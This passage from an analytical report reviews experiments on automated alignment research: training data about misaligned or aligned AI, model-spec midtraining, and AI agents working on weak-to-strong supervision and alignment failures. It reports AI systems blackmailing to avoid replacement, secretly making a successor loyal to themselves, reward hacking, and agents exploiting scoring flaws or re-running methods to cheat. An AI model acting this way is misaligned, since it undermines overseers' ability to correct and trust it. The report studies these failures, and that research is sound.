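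Alignment tests vary in how much compute they need. Under the limit Chen and colleagues set, 30 minutes on one chip per attempt, 200 attempts take at most 100 chip-hours, which a small organization could afford. But larger tests may be necessary. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in training efficiency may come from a few innovations that help more in larger training runs. Some alignment methods may behave the same way, and some failures may appear only in very capable models. In those cases, experiments near the largest scale would be the scarce input, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

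### Waiting and noticing

Some research cannot run in parallel. Ho and Whitfill note that researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and that some innovations may need to come in sequence. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. If each experiment needs a model trained with the lessons of the previous one, a research program gets about four attempts a year, however many agents it has. Correcting a bad framing could easily take several attempts, since agents may have to pursue the inherited approach until it fails, work out why, and then build an alternative.

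Speeding up only part of the work has limited value. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes that add up to the total cost, only one of which AI improves. If each accounts for half the cost, making one of them free only doubles overall efficiency. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. In much of alignment research, running experiments will probably become easy long before judging their results does.

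Judgment matters especially for rare discoveries. Suppose that one result in 200 is a real improvement, and that a reviewer approves 80 percent of real improvements and mistakenly approves 5 percent of everything else. Out of 200 results, she approves about 11, and on average fewer than one of those is real. Ten times as many agents would give her ten times as much to read, but the proportion of approved results that are real would stay at about 7 percent. A more accurate test would raise that proportion. On outcome-gradable problems with a trustworthy score, mistaken approvals are rare, so many attempts are worthwhile. On problems without a trustworthy score, a reviewer who favors familiar work would approve even fewer of the unusual results.

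### How well the assumptions fit alignment

Feedback from popularity is the assumption that best fits automated research. Automated researchers look up existing papers, reuse code and compare their methods with established ones, all of which is easier in a large agenda. But nobody knows whether an agenda attracts agents in proportion to its size, or more or less strongly than that. Researchers could find out by giving groups of agents the same problem with different sets of papers, split between two agendas 5 to 5, 8 to 2 or 9 to 1, and counting how many agents choose each agenda.

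A fixed set of agendas is less realistic, since agents may invent new ones. The urn also keeps every ball, whereas researchers stop reading old papers. Forgetting old work may not do much to reduce an early lead, however. If each new project replaces a randomly chosen old one, chance alone eventually eliminates one of the two agendas, and the agenda that began with 80 percent of projects has an 80 percent chance of surviving. Removing old papers from the agents' search index would therefore not correct an early lead by itself.

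The urn model also leaves out strategic action. *History Matters* criticises it on this ground as a model of competing products, because it omits moves such as a firm's pricing. In alignment, a company or funder could assign a thousand agents to a neglected agenda and erase an early lead within weeks, or assign them to the leading agenda and extend the lead.

The estimates of how well labor replaces computing power come from companies working mainly on capabilities, in years when people did nearly all the research. They may not hold for alignment, where many experiments are smaller and results are harder to judge. The correlation between agents' errors is also unmeasured but should be easier to estimate. Researchers could run many agents on finished projects with known answers and compare their mistakes with those of separate human teams. Counting how many agents use the same method would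 be a poor measure of this correlation, because agents can share a method without making the same mistakes.

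## Experiments on alignment writing as training data

Human writing can influence an AI agent even if nobody gives it an agenda, because the underlying model was probably trained on that writing. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, including novels, news reports and alignment papers about AI systems that deceive their testers or resist shutdown. Developers then train the model to act as an assistant. In a situation that this later training did not cover, the model may act like the AI systems described in its pretraining text.

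Self-fulfilling misalignment would occur if descriptions of misaligned AI in the training text made the resulting model less aligned. Alignment researchers would then help cause the behavior they warn about. They would also damage automated research, since nobody can rely on the results of a deceptive research agent.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by comparing four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and training as an assistant.

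The four models' training data differed only in the text about AI. The first model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the second, the researchers filtered out documents about AI, roughly 9 percent of the total, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The last two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which AI models had written for the experiment and which made up about 1 percent of the total. These were mock research papers, news articles and stories in which an AI has a chance to misbehave. The AI misbehaves in one model's set and declines to in the other's.

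Each of the 4,174 test questions describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources, but not those in the 1,503 drawn from a textbook.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the additional models in the last two rows, synthetic documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining. For the last column, the models had been through assistant training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

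| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Removing ordinary writing about AI cut misaligned answers from 45 to 31 percent, so that writing apparently did some harm. Adding documents about well-behaved AI helped far more, even on the textbook questions. The rise from 45 to 51 percent with negative documents is weaker evidence, because random guessing would give 50 percent. These documents also made no difference on the textbook questions. The 74 percent for negative documents added at the end is harder to dismiss, though each figure comes from a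 single training run.

Every model received the same assistant training, and the model with positive documents kept its lead. Surprisingly, the model that had read negative documents throughout did better than the unfiltered one, scoring 21 percent against 34 percent. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. Models that read negative documents only later, in midtraining or at the very end, stayed worse than the unfiltered model, at 42 to 43 percent, although they had read only about a tenth as much synthetic text.

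Developers can therefore put text about early alignment choices late in a model's training. A small amount of text at the end of training may affect the model more than a large amount used earlier.

The benefit of the positive documents may depend on how closely they matched the test. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that this explained much of the effect. The textbook questions only partly address this objection, because they have the same format and cover similar risks. Trials with fiction support the commenter's guess. Tice and colleagues added about 880 million tokens of public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and these had a much smaller effect than the targeted documents.

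### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the positive documents and another on as many tokens of the negative ones, while a third copy skipped this stage. All three then practiced mainly mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score. OpenAI left out safety training so that it could not mask or exaggerate the effect.

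On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On most of the chat tests, models trained on positive and negative documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as models trained on neither. One of these tests used real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception. Models trained on positive documents did better on a blackmail test, but those trained on negative ones did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. When the models worked as agents, for instance on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

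OpenAI tentatively suggests that both kinds of document make alignment failures more salient to the model, so later training corrects them more efficiently. Something similar could explain why negative documents throughout pretraining helped Tice and colleagues' model. If so, alignment writing affects what is salient to a model more than what the model predicts AI systems will do. That could still matter a great deal for an automated researcher. OpenAI also acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few, that other kinds of document might work better, and that the extra documents may have helped the models recognize tests.

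### Documents that explain

Researchers at Anthropic and its fellows program had more success with a different kind of document. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained base models on synthetic documents discussing a model spec, a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. They then trained the models on example conversations that followed the spec.

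In their simplest demonstration, two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model learned from identical examples to prefer some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy had earlier read documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other had read documents that attributed them to pro-American values. The first then preferred affordable art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The documents determined what lesson each copy drew from the same examples, much as a framing does in research.

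In a harder test, the model managed a company's email, where it learned that it might be replaced and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm. The combined training cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54 to 7 percent in another, while either stage alone left the rate much higher.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in Anthropic's own models. Training on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, reduced the blackmail rate in a test from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

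Several differences could explain why OpenAI's result was weaker. Anthropic's documents gave general principles and the reasons for them, while OpenAI's described what AI systems did in particular situations. Anthropic's later training also reinforced the content of the documents, whereas OpenAI's was about mathematics and code.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) report that the later training matters, based on experiments with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. One copy of a model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another on text about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both were then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first copy followed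 the charter 90 percent of the time, and the second chose profit 92 percent of the time.

But replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored profit reduced the first copy's rate of following the charter from 90 to 13 percent. The copy retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. In another model, switching from examples to reinforcement learning reduced the effect of the charter documents from 34 percentage points to 8. For rules that appeared in the documents but in none of the later examples, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller one.

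Other replications are also mixed. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a follow-up to Li and colleagues' work on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, found that training on chats instilled the traits robustly. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used midtraining documents to teach a model that unsafe behavior belongs only in a specially marked context. This reduced the harm from later training on dangerous advice in a 120-billion-parameter model, but the result did not replicate reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Using a prompt instead of the documents was simpler and worked at least as well.

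Taken together, these experiments suggest that earlier reading influences what later training leaves open, and often loses when the two conflict.

### Behavior and research ideas

These studies all measure how a model behaves, but none measures whether training on writing about AI changes which research ideas the model proposes. Early agendas could steer automated research through training text only if such writing had that effect.

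The effect on ideas could well be stronger. Developers can train on plenty of examples of good conduct but, as Carlsmith points out, few of good alignment research, so later training is less able to override what the model learned from earlier text. Baines and colleagues' model also kept its knowledge of the charter after it had mostly stopped acting on it, and research ideas depend heavily on what the researcher knows. But an agent can correct its ideas using results from its own experiments, which a model answering a multiple-choice question can't do.

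No published experiment appears to have varied the alignment literature in a model's training and then compared its research proposals. The nearest is probably *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which covers machine learning in general. The researchers trained models on 2,823 examples of proposals reconstructed from conference papers published in 2024, then scored the models' new proposals by how closely they matched papers from 2025. The largest model's score rose from 63.0 to 69.7. Training on the proposals alone added only 2.1 points, and the rest came from adding step-by-step reasoning about gaps in earlier work.

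Training a model on a field's papers can evidently bring its proposals closer to what the field does next. The score also favors such proposals, since one that nobody pursued would score badly however good it was. But all the trained models learned from the same literature, so the experiment cannot show whether a different literature would have led them to different ideas.

Comparing AI proposals with human papers has the same limitation. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that AI agents match the problems and motivations of human papers many times more often than they match the approaches. This could be because the agents inherited human research agendas or because they independently used good judgment about which problems to work on.

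### The missing experiment

A direct test would train copies of one base model on different alignment literatures. Researchers would choose two agendas and prepare sets of documents matched for length, style and quality. The first agenda would make up 80 percent of one set, half of another and 20 percent of a third, and a control copy would be trained on unrelated text. After identical later training, each copy would propose research, without a search tool, on a problem worded to favor neither agenda. Judges would then sort the proposals by agenda without knowing which copy had written each one.

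This experiment would measure how strongly an agenda's share of the training text draws new proposals to it, which the urn models have to assume. If 80 percent of the alignment writing in a model's training data were about one agenda, and 80 percent of the model's proposals were too, the attraction would be proportional to size. If the share of proposals were well above 80 percent, early leads would tend to grow. If it were well below, they would tend to fade.

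Researchers could also check what kind of influence the reading had. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) classifies ideas by why a study is needed and how it would be done, which would help separate a change of framing from a change of technique. To see whether the ideas had become less varied, researchers could measure how far apart they are in meaning, as *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) did. That study changed the papers in the prompt, not the training text.

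Existing models are hard to use for these experiments because they were trained on the alignment literature, and telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work reliably. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes this problem with asking modern models to imitate an earlier period. Training from scratch on restricted text would avoid the problem and is feasible for small models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one with 7.24 billion parameters and no knowledge of anything later than 1913. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose giving an AI only the knowledge that preceded a famous breakthrough and seeing whether it makes the discovery. In alignment, one could remove every paper on a research agenda from the training data and see whether the model reinvents the agenda. But Tice and colleagues' models cost about $35,000 each and were too weak for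 agentic work, so a model that could do research would cost much more.

A cheaper option is to invent a field, as Baines and colleagues invented their shipping trade. Researchers could write the literature of a fictional science in which the more popular of two agendas is wrong, midtrain a capable open model on it, and provide a simulator that returns experimental results. They could then count how many results agents receive before abandoning the wrong agenda. Abandonment should be judged by what the agents work on, because the charter-trained model kept endorsing rules that it mostly broke. Each literature would need several training runs to separate its effect from chance. Researchers could also end some copies' training with a few dissenting papers, to test whether a small correction can undo a large inherited literature.

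## An experiment on assigning research directions to AI agents

People can also influence an agent's research through its instructions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared two teams of AI agents working on the same alignment problem. Each agent on one team was assigned a different research direction to start from, while agents on the other team chose their own. This was a small but direct test of whether people can steer automated alignment research with a few words.

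### The problem and its score

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which stands in for humans supervising more capable AI systems. The problem and its score come from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI project by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023). They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers to see how well it could do without labeling mistakes. The score, performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the three models' performance.

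Suppose the weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model would be right 80 percent of the time if it learned from correct labels. If the strong model reaches 65 percent with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.25. At 79 percent the PGR would be 0.95, and if the strong model did worse than its teacher, the PGR would be negative. If the strong model could reach only 65 percent with correct labels, a single point of accuracy would change the PGR by 0.2, so it helps to choose two models whose accuracies are far apart.

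Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike worked on both the 2023 paper and the 2026 study, so the agents received this framing from people who had helped create it. The agents may also have picked it up from their training text.

### People and agents on the same task

The main task in the 2026 study was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. It resembles the task Burns and colleagues found hardest. On that task, their simplest method usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap, and almost never more than 20 percent.

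Wen and colleagues used a teacher model with half a billion parameters, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and a student model with 4 billion, Qwen3-4B-Base. The two models differed widely in ability, the teacher did better than chance, and a training run took less than two hours. Some test questions came from the same sources as the training data, and the rest came from other datasets. The researchers also set aside two tasks, checking answers to math problems and checking code, to see whether the agents' methods would work on other tasks.

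To get a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and another uses only the labels the teacher is confident about. A third uses the student's own judgments, and the last trains the student to write critiques that help the teacher. The best result was a PGR of 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. In the example above, that would raise accuracy from 64.6 to 79.4 percent. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

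The comparison favored the agents, because they received working code for existing methods and could invent new ones, while the people tuned the existing methods. The agents could also submit as many solutions as they liked for scoring on the test data, so the best score is probably somewhat too high. Some agents also exploited weaknesses in the scoring, and the researchers disqualified the entries they detected.

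The tasks the researchers had set aside are a better guide to what the agents achieved. The researchers adjusted the settings of two methods for the new data but left the methods themselves unchanged. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on math but made performance on coding worse. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

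### One team with directions and one without

The nine agents that reached 0.97 each had a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. A second team of nine, with no directions, progressed more slowly and finished lower, though Anthropic reports that it scored almost triple the human baseline, which would put it a little under 0.69. The agents could make more than half of the improvement without people suggesting a method, but the difference between the teams is large for so little human input.

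To measure idea diversity, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families. One family was self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Others included filtering the data, combining several models, and using a model's internal workings, and there was an "other" category for ideas that did not fit. At each step, the researchers calculated how the agents still at work were spread over the families, using Shannon entropy:

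H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the agents in family i, and the result is in bits. Entropy takes into account how evenly the agents are spread, as well as how many families they occupy. Some made-up cases with nine agents show the scale:

| Agents in each family | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0 bits |
| 7, 1, 1 | 0.99 bits |
| 3, 3, 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 1 in each of nine families | 3.17 bits |

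In the 7, 1, 1 case, the agents occupy three families, but the entropy is about the same as for an even split between two families.

In the team without directions, entropy fell quickly as the agents converged on a few families such as self-training. Wen and colleagues call this entropy collapse. The other team's ideas remained varied. Some of that variety is built into the design, since agents that receive different directions start in different places. The fact that their ideas continued to differ is more informative, because the agents could read each other's findings, copy each other's code and change direction whenever they wanted.

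The crowding into self-training probably came at least partly from what Claude had learned in training, which all nine copies shared, and not just from good early scores. During development, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of research ideas before running experiments, and self-training was heavily overrepresented there too. This kind of correlation between agents limits the value of adding more of them.

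The evidence that directions improved the final score is weaker than the difference between the teams suggests. The researchers ran only one team of nine in each condition. Because the members of a team share their findings, one agent's lucky discovery can raise everyone's scores. The confidence intervals for entropy also wrongly treat the agents as if each had worked alone, since they come from resampling individual agents.

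The directions gave the agents information as well as variety, because whoever chose nine plausible starting points had already done some of the research. Giving all nine agents the same good direction, or giving each a random direction from a long list, would help separate the two effects. Variety may not have mattered, since in the later study of ten alignment failures Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the breadth of agents' ideas and their scores.

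### Vague directions and detailed instructions

More detailed guidance made the agents' results worse. Wen and colleagues present this finding as preliminary, because it comes from their development logs and they did not test it at full scale, but they saw the same pattern in many runs.

The researchers first tried a fixed workflow in which the agent had to propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick check, train the model in full, analyze the results and start again. Agents did worse with this workflow than with none. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, the workflow led the agent to start a full training run before it had checked the assumption. Agents without a workflow tended to test the assumption in a small experiment first, and trained the model in full only if it held.

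The pool of ideas that Claude had written in advance also led to much worse results than vague directions. The pool leaned toward self-training and contained many ideas that sounded principled but failed in practice. Agents that had committed to these ideas kept wasting computing power on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have redirected it. Having models generate more ideas, check them and debate them reduced the skew toward self-training but did not remove it. Because Claude wrote these ideas, their failure is weak evidence of how agents would do with specific ideas from human experts.

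A mechanical rule could also maintain variety. Evolutionary search keeps and modifies ideas according to their scores, and it can reserve extra attempts for neglected directions. Wen and colleagues object that such a rule uses only the score. If the first attempt in a direction fails because training became unstable, the rule may drop that direction entirely, while an agent that reads the training logs can correct a setting and try again. This matters for path dependence because one badly configured run could otherwise remove a promising direction from the search.

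Agents could share findings without losing variety. The most effective sharing method the researchers tried was to copy all the team's findings into each agent's workspace, where the agent could browse them freely. Agents that had to query a shared database mostly searched by keyword, so they missed findings they would not have thought to look for.

These results complicate Nesov's argument that people can hand over only directions they have described clearly enough. The directions that worked best here were deliberately vague. But the problem was very clear and came with data, working code and a numerical score, so an agent could quickly test its interpretation of a vague direction. The same vagueness might well be harmful on a problem in agent foundations, where there would be no score to reveal a misreading.

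### Directions that people expected to fail

Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many research directions that the researchers had expected to fail. They describe five of the agents' methods, which scored from 0.62 to 0.93. One of the simpler methods, which scored 0.68, first trains the student only on the half of the examples that the teacher is most confident about. It then trains the student on all the examples at half the learning rate, so that the less reliable labels change it less.

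The researchers describe another method, "overlap density", as alien. It checks each of the teacher's labels against how the student already represents the examples internally. A label ranks higher if, for instance, examples that the student represents similarly have the same label. The student then trains on the top-ranked half of the labels. This method scored 0.75. The researchers could still follow how it worked. In general, they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them.

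Wen and colleagues do not say which of the five they had doubted, or how often their doubts proved correct. Even so, human expectations would have been a poor reason to exclude directions from this search. At $22 an hour, an agent can explore an unpromising direction for a day for about $530, and one success can justify the cost of many failures. The researchers also suggest that if research taste is judged only by results, it is debatable whether the work needs taste or just a diverse set of directions. This is plausible where a program can identify the successes.

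### What people had already decided

People chose the problem, the score, the two models and the data before the agents began. Bowkis and colleagues cite the study as an example of an early stage of automation, in which agents do fairly open-ended work but people set the targets and high-level directions.

Some of these choices have known weaknesses. In 2023, Burns and colleagues warned that their setup might make the problem look easier than it will be, for two reasons. First, a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may learn to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes, whereas a weak model's mistakes may be harder for today's strong models to imitate. Second, today's models have read a lot of text by people who do the tasks well, which may make the ability easy to draw out, and no such text would exist for superhuman performance. Burns and colleagues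 called improving the setup a key priority for future work.

The agents had no reason to make the setup more realistic, because that would not have raised their PGR. Researchers did broaden the problem between 2023 and 2026, but they did so before handing it to the agents. The later study allowed any method of drawing out the strong model's abilities, even one that did not rely on the student generalizing from its teacher's labels.

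Wen and colleagues chose small models partly for speed, which unintentionally put some research directions at a disadvantage. They note that directions involving reinforcement learning or in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt) mostly failed because the models were too limited, and might work on more capable ones. An agent that later reads only that reinforcement learning failed may rule it out for large models too, so logs of failed attempts need to include the model's size.

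Success on small models did not carry over reliably either. The researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and data on which chat responses are more helpful. The method estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels using the strong model's own predictions. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but its PGR on the original chat task was 0.78, well short of the record.

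A single failed transfer is weak evidence about the rest of the agents' methods. The strong model's preferences on the new data were too weak to correct many labels, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured these preferences badly, since they tried only a one-token choice between response A and response B. Letting the model reason before choosing might have worked better. But they accept that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the models and data the agents developed them on. They propose having agents work with several domains and datasets during the search, then testing the resulting methods on new ones.

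## An experiment on agents that read the literature first

An agent that first surveys published research may pick up a field's habits more directly than one given only a starting direction. Chen and colleagues set agents to work on ten alignment failures, and the agents began by surveying published work. Their study is the best evidence so far on whether published alignment work steers automated research. It also tested whether ideas from experienced researchers add anything to what the agents read.

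### From the survey to the score

Each project dealt with one failure, such as jailbreaks (disguised requests that get a model to help with something harmful) or hallucination (here, claims that a given source doesn't support). First, four "librarian" agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web and wrote a shared survey of published methods. One covered safety training in general, another covered methods aimed at the project's failure, a third covered that failure's causes and measurement, and the last covered recent related work. Each entry gave the training objective, steps and settings needed to reproduce a method.

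Five research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeatedly trying to improve their results. To choose a method, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of the team's results, then searched the web again. Before training anything, it described the method in a short paper with at least five references to earlier work, and a monitoring model checked the code. The target models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the rules forbade training them on benchmark data or on a stronger model's answers. The survey, repeated searches and required references encouraged the agents to stay close to published work.

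The score starts from how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closes on each benchmark, where 1 is perfect:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean penalizes uneven progress. If a method closes 50, 50 and 4 percent of three gaps, the ordinary average is about 35 percent but the geometric mean is about 22 percent. A method that leaves any benchmark no better than before scores zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced performance on general tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

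The agents proposed 1,601 methods. The best method for each failure closed from 26 percent of the gap, for sycophancy, to 96 percent, for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Each of these methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Monitoring caught 39 attempts at cheating, none of which became a reported result. Most were repeat runs of an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance.

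### Convergence on published methods

For sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. According to Chen and colleagues' figures, one type of training accounted for at least 88 percent of proposals in seven of the ten projects. The most common type differed between failures, which suggests that the agents were following the literature on each problem rather than applying one habit of Claude's to everything.

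According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents did improve the methods they found, refining the favored ones over many iterations. To reduce sycophancy, for example, they often adjusted the model's internal state as it generated answers, to steer it away from agreeing with the user, and then used the resulting answers as training examples.

The agents also changed methods on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty. They began mostly with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and switched to preference optimization about halfway through, once it performed better. Agents can evidently abandon an inherited default when scores show that another method works better. But preference optimization is also a standard method, so these two cases are weak evidence about whether agents would go beyond published methods.

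Convergence could also mean that the popular method was the best one. Restricted versions of the sycophancy project provide some evidence for this. When the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, their best method closed 4.5 or 6.0 percent of the gap, depending on what data they could use, compared with 26.4 percent without restrictions. Allowing one form of self-distillation, in which the model learns from a frozen copy of itself, raised the figure from 4.5 to 18.7 percent. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, but the differences are large, and much of the popularity of training on the model's own outputs was probably due to its better results.

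How alike the agents seem depends on how finely their ideas are sorted. In the privacy project, 96 percent of proposals used supervised fine-tuning, but when the researchers sorted the ideas into finer families, they found that the agents kept exploring until the end. A Claude agent had drawn up those families from the literature, so a new idea might have been given an old label.

The most direct test of the literature's influence was removing the survey. In sycophancy runs without internet access, the agents closed 29.4 percent of the gap with a survey and 20.7 percent without one. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeat runs under the same conditions differed by more than these 8.7 points. The normal setup, which had both the survey and the internet, reached only 23.3 percent. The survey may well help, but these runs can't establish that.

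They also don't show whether the survey determines which methods agents choose, since the comparison covers scores and not the content of the proposals. Claude had also presumably learned much of the literature in training, so removing the survey doesn't remove that knowledge. A better test would keep the survey but vary how much of it covers each method. If teams mostly proposed the methods their survey favored, and kept doing so after those methods scored poorly, that would be strong evidence of path dependence.

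### Ideas from experienced researchers

To test human guidance, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas for fixing seven of the failures. The ideas came from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the failures, and who had up to eight hours per idea. When the researchers implemented the ideas as written, the best one closed 12 percent of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 26 percent for the agents' best method, and 10 percent on jailbreaks, compared with 67 percent. This comparison is unfair to the people, because they could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' figures are the best of roughly 150 attempts.

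A fairer test of steering used thirty new runs, each starting from one of the human ideas. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully and then improve on it, and they could switch to another only after giving it a proper try. In another thirty runs, on the same failures and models, the agents chose their own directions. The two groups reached similar scores.

Varied human ideas did not help either. On jailbreaks, the researchers compared teams given no human idea, teams given one idea that all five agents shared, and teams given five different ideas, one per agent, with seven runs of each. The teams with five ideas started out more varied, with an entropy of 1.9 bits against 1.5 for a shared idea, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of every eleven methods belong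 to the same family. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though within the margin of error.

So the influence of a starting idea can fade quickly, even when an agent is instructed to keep returning to it. For this kind of choice, the research looks close to ergodic in David's sense. This is only weak evidence against a strong version of Nesov's argument, because a recipe for training a model is much smaller than a research agenda. Every team also had the same problem, benchmarks and limit of about 30 minutes of training per method.

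Chen and colleagues caution that the experiment does not test whether human ideas help. All sixty runs began with a survey of the same literature, which was full of human ideas, and thirty runs received one more. Early human work could therefore have strongly influenced everything the agents did, even if both groups performed equally well.

The extra idea probably differed little from what the survey already contained. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were essentially the same: train the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question. Their write-ups cited some of the same papers. People who publish on a failure have also read its literature, so they tend to propose ideas that a good search would also find. An idea from somebody outside the field, or an unpublished one, might have made more difference.

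### Asking for unusual methods

A panel of Claude models rated each idea from 1 to 100 for how surprising it would be to someone who knew the literature. The human ideas averaged 42, typical agent ideas 33 and the agents' winning methods 36. By this measure the agents' ideas were a little more conventional than the humans', but the agents were also Claude models, so the judges may share their sense of what is obvious.

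Chen and colleagues then reran the sycophancy and power-seeking projects with one new rule. An agent could train a method only if a judge with web access rated the method's surprise above 60. Agents could resubmit as often as they liked.

| | Sycophancy, normal rules | Sycophancy, novelty required | Power seeking, normal rules | Power seeking, novelty required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise rating of the best method | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
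| Gap closed on the benchmarks | 23% | 34% | 41% | 41% |

The agents could evidently come up with less conventional methods when they had to, and doing so did not lower their benchmark scores. The gain on sycophancy might be due to chance, given how much those scores varied between repeat runs.

Results were mixed on Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to draw out bad behavior and another grades the responses. On power seeking, the unusual method was much safer than the ordinary one at every conversation length. On sycophancy, it was worse than the ordinary method and only slightly better than the untrained model, despite its higher benchmark score. Given two failures and one clear success, a novelty rule looks worth trying alongside a normal search, but not in place of one. The agents' convergence is at least partly a default that a simple rule can change.

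### Why variety helped in one study and not the other

These results seem to contradict the weak-to-strong study, in which agents with assigned directions stayed varied and scored much higher. But the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Problem | Weak-to-strong supervision, where tuned published methods scored poorly | Well-studied failures with published remedies |
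| Human guidance | A vague direction for each agent | A detailed method |
| Published work supplied | Working code for existing methods | A shared survey of methods |
| Comparison | One team with guidance, one without | 30 runs with guidance, 30 without |
| Lasting variety from guidance | Yes | No, in the jailbreak test |
| Effect of guidance on scores | Large improvement | None detected |

Chance may be part of the explanation, because one lucky team could have produced the weak-to-strong result. The null result comes from many more runs, but it does not show that lasting variety is useless, because the varied human ideas on jailbreaks never led to lasting variety. The lack of correlation between breadth of ideas and scores does not show this either, because the ten projects differed in many other ways.

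Variety helps most on tasks where the obvious approach is bad. For a failure like sycophancy, the literature already contains a decent method, and much of the work is refinement. On average, the agents reached about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter of a run. In the weak-to-strong study, the published methods did poorly, so there was more to gain from trying other approaches.

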